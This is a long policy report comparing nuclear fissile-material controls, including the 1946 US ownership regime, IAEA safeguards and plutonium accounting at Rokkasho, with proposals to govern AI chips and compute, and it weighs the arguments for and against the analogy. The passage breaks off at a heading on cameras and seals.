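# Fissile material control as an analogy for governing AI compute

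## Enriched uranium, AI chips and the comparison between them

Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. Since the 1940s governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling who makes this material, who holds it and where it goes. Some researchers and officials now want similar controls on AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Others think the comparison is misleading. The two sides disagree mostly about which features of uranium made it controllable and whether chips share them.

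### From ore to fuel or bomb

Uranium is about 100 times more common than silver, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle*. But uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split easily, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope.

A mill crushes the mined ore and refines it into a concentrate called yellowcake, at a yield of one to four pounds per ton of ore. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Enrichment, the next step, is the difficult one because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. Centrifuges spin the gas at enormous speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves to the outside, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, and the remaining gas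 holds slightly more uranium-235. Each pass achieves very little, so operators send the gas through many machines in turn. Once the uranium-235 content reaches 3–5%, a fuel factory can press the uranium into ceramic pellets for a power reactor. To make a bomb, operators continue enriching, typically to 90% or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) stresses that a commercial plant that makes reactor fuel can be rearranged to enrich uranium for bombs.

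Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and operators at a reprocessing plant then separate it chemically from the rest of the spent fuel. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

Getting the fissile material, whether enriched uranium or plutonium, is the hardest step in making a bomb. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 80% of the American wartime programme's money went on plants to produce fissile material, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for the uranium complex at Oak Ridge, out of a total of $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time.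 Physicists in many countries knew the basic science before 1945. In Wellerstein's account, Germany's scientists were not far behind in understanding, but their country never came close to industrial production. This is why later governments focused on controlling the material and the plants that make it, and less on restricting knowledge of basic physics.

### Why the line is at 20%

Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is classed as low-enriched (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched (HEU). The 20% limit came out of an argument about exports rather than a law of nature. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had just offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes,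 and policy required that fuel for research reactors abroad be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined weapons grade.

Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10% safe in any amount. Between 10% and 20%, a weapon would be very hard to make but not impossible, so he proposed also limiting the total that any one country could hold. He accepted 20% because research reactors would lose little performance at that level and cost little more to run. The 20% limit was a compromise between usefulness and risk, and was meant to work only together with the cap on quantity. The cap was soon dropped because the reactors that customers wanted needed too much fuel. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit too and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, a decision it spent the decades after 1978 trying to reverse. The 20% limit returned as the international standard, but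 without the cap on quantity.

The omission is now in dispute because companies want to build power reactors that use uranium enriched to just under 20%, in far larger amounts than research reactors ever used. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that such fuel could be used in a weapon and that regulators should cap power-reactor fuel at 10–12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the case unconvincing and complained that it almost completely dismissed the drawbacks of a lower cap for nuclear technology. After seventy years, specialists still disagree about where to set the limit on a scale that has no natural break near 20%.

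### The treaty and the agency

Two institutions give these distinctions legal force. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons and agree to negotiate disarmament. All other members renounce such weapons and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies safeguards to check that these other members comply. It audits each state's records of nuclear material, sends inspectors and installs surveillance equipment. Most members have also signed an Additional Protocol, which helps the agency look for activities that a state has not declared. The IAEA has no authority over how states guard their material against theft. The treaty is also under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without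 Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the latest failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran over wording that faulted Iran.

### Chips and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and using it mostly means multiplying and adding them. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does a huge number of these calculations in parallel. This computing power is called compute, and its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

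Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 manages about 10<sup>15</sup> (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy roughly 11,600 of these chips for 100 days if all of them worked at full speed throughout. In practice a developer needs considerably more, because chips never sustain full speed while waiting for data and for one another. Governments have also used total FLOP to set regulatory thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>.

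American export rules grade individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, that gives 1,000 × 16, or about 16,000. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length keeps it from scoring higher just for using less precise numbers. Like the enrichment percentage for uranium, TPP measures quality but not quantity. Hafstad saw in 1954 that a limit on quality alone leaves a gap, and a TPP limit leaves much the same gap because a buyer can acquire many chips just below it.

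The same chips can be used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model on thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the model's errors. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get an answer. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving millions of people takes many chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, note that training and inference can look different from outside, because a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads locally stored data.

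### Two versions of the comparison

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often say that chips are "like uranium" without elaborating. The phrase covers two different comparisons, which suggest different controls.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set the goal to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that both are intricate and expensive to manufacture, and that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95% between compute and performance on standard tests. Their proposed controls closely follow the nuclear model. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident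 cameras, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete chips. These controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. For rival great powers, the paper relies chiefly on deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

The other comparison treats training as enrichment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets it out in an appendix. Uranium ore is processed into yellowcake and then enriched to a low or high level. Similarly, raw materials are made into chips, which are used to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. A footnote makes the mapping stricter. Chips process data, so an individual chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The appendix is not consistent about this, since the caption to its diagram pairs chips with uranium as the input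 that is hard to produce.

| Nuclear side | Chip as material | Chip as centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Raw materials for chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | Chip-making machine | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | Data centre |
| Enrichment | Chip manufacture | Training |
| Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chip | Highly capable model |

Whether AI chips are compared to fissile material or to centrifuges determines what an inspector has to check. If chips are like fissile material, possessing them is the danger, and inspectors need to track how many there are, where they are and whether any are missing. The IAEA does this for plutonium using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a first bomb cannot be ruled out. If chips are like centrifuges, an inspector learns little from even a complete and accurate count, because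 centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a declared, licensed data centre can train either a harmless model or a dangerous one. The inspector would also need information about the computing itself, which is harder to check and involves commercial secrets. How long the machines run also matters, as it does in estimates of breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

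The products also differ, since highly enriched uranium is a metal that someone has to guard, ship and use up, while training produces a file. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear history offers no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which would let a moderately skilled person skip the enormous cost of training. Leaked bomb designs did not have this effect because the recipient still lacked the fissile material, whereas leaked weights are the finished product. This weakness in the analogy tends to be easier to see when chips are compared to centrifuges than when they are compared to uranium.

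In one respect, chips resemble enriched uranium more than they resemble centrifuges. A bomb-maker no longer needs centrifuges once the uranium is enriched, but a model needs chips every time it runs. Whoever controls chips therefore keeps some control over a model after training, even if it leaks, at least over its large-scale use. Neither comparison is fully correct, so anyone proposing to combine material accounting with breakout calculations based on centrifuges needs to state which features of chips the proposal relies on.

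### Supporters and critics

Supporters base their case on the properties of the hardware, and Heim and colleagues list four. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because physical objects can be withheld from a buyer, which is much harder with data or algorithms. They are quantifiable, in operations per second and the speed of their connections. And they come from a concentrated supply chain, several steps of which depend on one firm or a handful. Sastry and colleagues think chips may even have the advantage over nuclear goods on this last property, since each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They are also encouraged that there has been no act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and give the control regime some of the credit. How much it deserves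 is a matter of judgement, since nobody can know what would have happened without it. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that chips emit no radiation, which makes border detectors and many inspection techniques useless for finding them, and that the nuclear regime grew piecemeal out of crises. Heim and colleagues add that control over compute could serve authoritarian governments and infringe civil liberties.

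Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue against the analogy in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), first because AI is more general. Nuclear technology has one application of overwhelming geopolitical importance, the bomb, and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector and is not itself a weapon. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) similarly points out that a power reactor can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, while the AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest, since some countries reprocess spent fuel to make new reactor fuel and the status of uranium enriched to just below 20% is disputed, but it is still clearer than any equivalent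 line for AI.

Kahn and Horowitz next object that AI has no excludable input. They argue that reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China show that even tight controls can be evaded, that the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States will not last, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Nuclear technology, by contrast, depends in their view on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. That contrast is doubtful, because uranium ore is widespread and bomb material is scarce mainly because enrichment and reprocessing are difficult. Fissile material is therefore closer to chips than they allow. Their argument about algorithms is much stronger. The physics that determines how much uranium a bomb needs has not changed since 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Heim and colleagues, who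 support compute controls, accept this point but reply that the most capable models at any moment will still come from a few developers with very large stocks of chips, as long as extra compute keeps improving models.

The remaining objection is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. Kahn and Horowitz allow an exception only for a future superintelligence that gave its maker a lasting lead. If they are right, there is no threshold number of chips at which danger begins. They accept that export controls delay competitors, and Sastry and colleagues write that compute controls may influence when a capability spreads more than whether it does. The two sides are therefore closer on this point than the title of the commentary suggests. They disagree more about institutions. Kahn and Horowitz would work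 through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization and think an "IAEA for AI" would take effort away from other work.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which by one reading failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people once made similar ones. Hatz counts even the finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a lesson. This is a fair answer to critics who only list differences, but it does not help someone who wants to copy a particular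 control, because a copied control works only if chips share the feature that made the original work. The sample is also skewed, since Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

The comparison therefore goes feature by feature, through ten nuclear episodes that range from the American government's ownership of uranium after 1946 to the inspection arrangements at Finland's spent-fuel repository. The report pairs each episode with its closest existing or proposed counterpart for AI chips, using evidence from 2025 and 2026 where there is any. Each comparison first describes what the nuclear arrangement controlled, who ran it, and how well it worked when someone had a reason to cheat. It then describes the chip arrangement and checks whether it has the feature that the nuclear arrangement depended on. Some episodes, such as plutonium accounting at Japan's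 Rokkasho plant, compare chips to fissile material. Others, such as Iran's breakout time, also compare them to centrifuges, and a similarity to one may not hold for the other.

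## US government ownership of uranium after 1946 and the commercial market for AI chips

In August 1946 Congress made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material in the United States and of almost every plant that could produce it. American companies could not own any fissile material until 1964. By contrast, companies designed AI chips, sold millions of them and built an enormous business on them before officials began to ask who should be allowed to hold them.

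### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* to establish "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body with five members, took ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. It also owned the plants that produced them, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Mining companies could still own uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it.

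These rules kept private companies out of nuclear power as well as weapons. A company running its own nuclear power station would have produced plutonium, which the Act forbade.

Congress could choose the strictest form of control because very few people would lose anything when the Act took effect. The government had paid for the wartime plants, and firms such as DuPont had worked there as contractors. No utility was selling electricity from a reactor, and the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not open until 1957.

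The Act did what Congress intended at home, since no American company had bomb material of its own to sell. It achieved much less abroad. Toby Ord, one of the researchers whose work Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies had already got past the Manhattan Project's security, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Act's secrecy rules also shut out Britain, a wartime partner. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* links the resentment this caused to Britain's decision to develop its own weapons.

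### The plan for international ownership

While Congress was debating the Act, the Truman administration was working on a plan to put the same material and plants under international ownership. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee, and David Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired its panel of advisers. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every enrichment plant and every reactor able to make plutonium in quantity. Countries would keep only the activities the panel considered safe, such as research and power reactors running on fuel from the authority.

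The panel preferred ownership to inspection because ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If governments could lawfully run enrichment plants, an inspector who found one would have to work out what it was for. If only the authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a great lead.

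Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and had the United States give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that governments should ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition.

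According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues blame Soviet fears of permanent American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting them. Their explanation fits the dispute well, since it was mainly about which government had to give something up first. An American offer to share control of AI chips would start from a similar imbalance, because American companies own most of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues have nonetheless revived the idea of international control for new technologies, while conceding that states would have to give up a lot of sovereignty.

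### From ownership to licences

Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Defence remained the paramount objective, but the policy statement, reproduced on the US government's publications site govinfo, also includes an aim to "strengthen free competition in private enterprise". Companies could now build and run their own reactors under a licence from the Commission, but they could not own the fuel. According to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a trade-law site, the United States kept title to all special nuclear material (the new name for fissionable material) that a licensed plant used or produced, including plutonium formed in a company's own reactor.

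That arrangement lasted ten years, until Congress gave up the government's title to the material in August 1964 and deleted an earlier finding that such title was essential to national defence and security. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material and had to guard it and account for it. The government kept running the country's enrichment plants until the 1990s. It allowed private ownership of reactors first, then fuel, and finally the enrichment plants, which could most easily make bomb material.

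Most proposals for chips resemble the licensing that remained after 1964 more than the state ownership of 1946. The scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues favour includes licensed sales and inspections and leaves chips in private hands. But the government could offer chip owners less in return for accepting a licence. An American utility in 1954 accepted one because it could not enter the nuclear power business otherwise. A company that already owns a million AI chips would gain nothing from a licence to own them, and US chip rules, which mainly concern exports, do not require one.

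### How many chips, and who makes them

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) that manufacturers will ship 25.95 million of these chips in 2027. That is 64.5% more than in 2026, which implies 2026 shipments of about 15.8 million. It also gives growth rates for Nvidia and Google, which can be used to calculate each company's 2026 shipments.

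| Designer | 2026, implied (millions) | 2027, forecast (millions) | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.7 | 9.1 | 35% |
| Google | 3.4 | 8.0 | 31% |
| All others | 4.7 | 8.8 | 34% |
| Total | 15.8 | 26.0 | 100% |

Estimates of AI chip volumes vary because most companies do not publish unit sales. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports that analysts at Fubon put Nvidia's 2026 figure at 8.2 million. Quarterly estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, add up to about 7.7 million chips from all the main designers in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

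These millions of chips come from very few designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together have the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity in chips they designed. Several of them rely on the same specialist partners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google sets the overall architecture of its chips, known as TPUs, while Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Amazon's own Annapurna Labs designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and Alchip. Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026) reports a DIGITIMES forecast that Nvidia's designs will account for more than half of high-end AI servers in 2026 and Broadcom's for another 29%.

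Fabrication is even more concentrated. TSMC makes the main processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and the four compete for the same high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC alone can meet Google's demand in 2028, and Intel has reportedly won orders to produce millions of TPUs. DIGITIMES expects shortages of glass fabric, circuit-board materials and memory to limit the supply of the best chips. Large volumes have so far strained these suppliers without adding many new ones.

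China is the main exception. Huawei overtook Nvidia there during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to take nearly all of the Chinese market. The US government has much less influence over chips from that separate supply chain.

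### Who buys and owns them

Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier. Of this, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the companies with the largest data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which cites the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industry and other businesses.

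Ownership is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around five million H100s. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the leading American owners. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

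That leaves about a quarter of the total for everyone else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the larger specialised clouds and estimates that there are at least dozens more. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects supported by governments outside the United States, made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips too. It is harder to establish how many countries hold large numbers of chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies rather than places, and an American company may well install them abroad. China is the only country with its own category.

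The big buyers of AI chips are still spending heavily. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies will spend more than $886.7 billion on capital investment in 2026, with five North American firms accounting for nearly 90% of it. Much of that money will pay for buildings, power and cooling, but the total gives an idea of the scale of a government buyout of the industry.

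### Whether mass production defeats control

One argument against control is that chip output is now so large that even a tiny percentage error covers a serious quantity. A control system that kept track of 99.9% of the chips shipped in 2026 would still lose about 15,800. That is more than the 11,600 H100s that could in theory complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 100 days, and many of the missing chips would be much faster than an H100. Nvidia's B300 counts as roughly two and a half H100s in Epoch AI's figures. Whoever had the missing chips would still have to gather them in one place with enough power and fast connections. As output grows, the same error rate would lose more chips each year.

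Nuclear controls also cover bulk production, since power reactors use thousands of tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, but bomb-grade material stays out of ordinary trade. AI chips have no such separation, because Google and Meta use large numbers of them to choose advertisements and recommend content as well as to train their most advanced models. A rule strict enough to account for every powerful chip would therefore burden many owners with no interest in dangerous models, and their customers, whereas there were no such owners or customers in 1946.

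Supporters of control can reply that regulators could start with the factories instead of following every chip from owner to owner. Nearly all the best chips pass through a few companies, and most then go to buyers whose purchases are too large to hide. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Amazon had about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips running for the AI company Anthropic at one site in Indiana by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that leakage has not changed the overall balance, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to catch up significantly with the American cloud companies.

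The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Mass production makes it very hard to guarantee that nobody outside the rules ever collects enough chips for one large training run. It is much less of an obstacle to a government trying to limit a rival's total computing power, because the rival would need a steady supply in quantities that only a few factories can produce. Mass production is therefore a more serious problem for someone worried mainly about terrorists or small groups than for someone worried mainly about competition between large states, at least until China's own factories can produce enough.

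The supporters' argument about buyers may also be weakening. Nvidia's revenue from buyers outside the hyperscale group grew by 195% in a year, and those buyers' share of its data-centre sales rose from roughly 31% to 44%. Google and Amazon are also making more of their own chips, which DIGITIMES expects to help custom designs outsell general-purpose graphics processors for the first time in 2027. A control that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss more of the market each year, although TSMC would still see most of the orders.

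### Company heads and heads of state

State ownership also settled who could decide to use nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, starts from the fact that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have no comparable weapon, but they also make individual decisions with very large consequences, because they choose when to release models that other people might use to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful to the extent that it draws attention to this concentration of power. She criticizes other uses of it, including officials' habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project.

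Her comparison does not make state control look like an easy remedy. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with the current arrangement, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. Government ownership gave the decision to an elected official, which improved accountability, but it did not spread the power among more people.

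Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the nationalisation of AI companies, which he regards as dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. This would go further than Congress had to go in 1946, when the government already owned the plants. The Genesis Mission is a federal plan to combine government research resources with those of technology companies. A South China Morning Post commentary on the plan describes the American state as a former owner that has become a "mere tenant".

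OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents most of it from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to influence their models could impose conditions on those few suppliers without owning either company. This would not work for Google or Meta, which develop advanced models largely on chips they own.

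## Plutonium accounting at Rokkasho and counting AI chips

A government that lets private companies own dangerous material has to check that they still have it. Nuclear inspectors do this by keeping accounts, which is hardest at reprocessing plants, where operators dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. Japan ran a small reprocessing plant at Tokai from 1977 and is building a much larger one at Rokkasho, in the north.

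Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that Rokkasho's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has postponed the plant's completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The local governor has said the company will miss that too, but the national government insists the date stands. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the plant to recover no plutonium before then. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the company plans to extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the six months after September 2027 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. Japan already owned about 44.4 tonnes in March 2025. Although Rokkasho has not opened, it is the best example of the limits of nuclear accounting, because the IAEA spent about twenty years working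 out how to inspect a plant of its size.

### The material balance

Inspectors divide a plant into areas and treat each one somewhat like a bank account. The operator measures everything in the area at the start of a period, records whatever enters and leaves, and measures everything again at the end. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", PB is the beginning stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the ending stock. Suppose an area begins with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 520 kg. According to the records, 80 kg should remain. If the operator measures 78 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

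The meaning of that 2 kg depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies have identification numbers and can be counted, so the MUF for a store of assemblies should be zero, and any other figure suggests a mistake or diversion. Once the operator has chopped up and dissolved the fuel, the plutonium is in liquids and powders, known as "bulk" material, which must be measured instead. Every term in the equation then has a measurement error, so the MUF is unlikely to be exactly zero. It is sometimes negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

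At Rokkasho, operators make the first accurate measurement of plutonium in the tank that receives the dissolved fuel. Instruments blow air through tubes dipped in the liquid, and the pressure needed to push the bubbles out gives the liquid's level and density. Operators then take a sample to find out how much plutonium each litre contains. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson 2009), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a fault found in this system during trials. The builders had put sheaths around the tubes to keep them steady, but air collected under the sheaths and gave false pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Such an error is worse than ordinary scatter because it pushes every reading in the same direction, so averaging the readings doesn't remove it.

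Some plutonium never reaches a tank where anyone can measure it well. It stays in pipes, pumps and evaporators, clings to the metal tubes that held the fuel, or goes out with the waste. The IAEA publishes the error it expects when a competent operator closes the material balance. One standard deviation is 0.2% for an enrichment plant, 0.5% for a factory making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant and 25% for a separate store of waste.

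### How much plutonium matters, and how quickly

An error of 1% is worrying only if 1% of the plutonium is a large amount, which the IAEA judges by its significant quantity. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the workshops and tested everything else. These estimates guide how often inspectors should check. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares them with the agency's detection goals.

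| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in fresh fuel and other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material. An IAEA advisory group proposed the original numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency never presented them as legal limits.

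The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is larger than the amount in a finished weapon because it allows for losses during manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to people who call it the minimum needed for a bomb, or the approximate amount in one. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. His organisation estimates that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and that a state with little skill would need 6 kg for a twenty-kiloton bomb. Adding losses brings the second estimate close to the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, which therefore seems reasonable for an inexperienced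 state but much too high for an experienced one like Japan.

His complaint about timing is harder to answer. He accepts the estimate that converting metal into bomb parts takes 7–10 days, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the agency's goal is to detect a theft of the metal within a month, by which time the bomb could be finished. Even a goal that matched the conversion time would leave diplomats no time to act. He adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals require, partly for lack of money and partly because governments resist.

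Money also helps explain why the figures have not changed. Inspectors visit often enough that nobody should be able to divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore calculates that cutting the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is already chronically short of funds. The significant quantity therefore reflects what member states will pay for as well as a physical estimate.

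### What a 1% error means at Rokkasho

Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, so the plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error on 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The company's plan implies a little less plutonium per tonne of fuel, so the total would be 6.4 tonnes and the error 64 kg, or eight significant quantities.

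In practice, the agency could miss losses well above 80 kg, because 80 kg is only one standard deviation of the measurement error and an honest operator's plant will often show a gap of that size. For the agency to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss while accusing an honest operator no more than 5% of the time, the loss has to be about 3.3 times that error. This is some 260 kg of plutonium, enough for more than thirty bombs.

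More frequent accounting makes a sudden theft much easier to detect. At Rokkasho, the IAEA plans to check the plutonium inside the process about every ten days. Each ten-day period would cover roughly 220 kg, and a 1% measurement error would be 2.2 kg, so in principle a theft of 8 kg all at once would stand out. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the error in measuring the plutonium still in the pipes. More frequent checks also don't help against slow theft, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Someone who removed 220 grams every ten days would have 8 kg within a year, and each theft would be a tenth of the error in that period's balance.

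Cochran concludes that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. Ehinger and Johnson, who describe the inspection system from the inside, write that everyone always recognised that the instruments could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity from a commercial plant. They disagree with Cochran about how far other methods can compensate.

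### Cameras, seals and tanks

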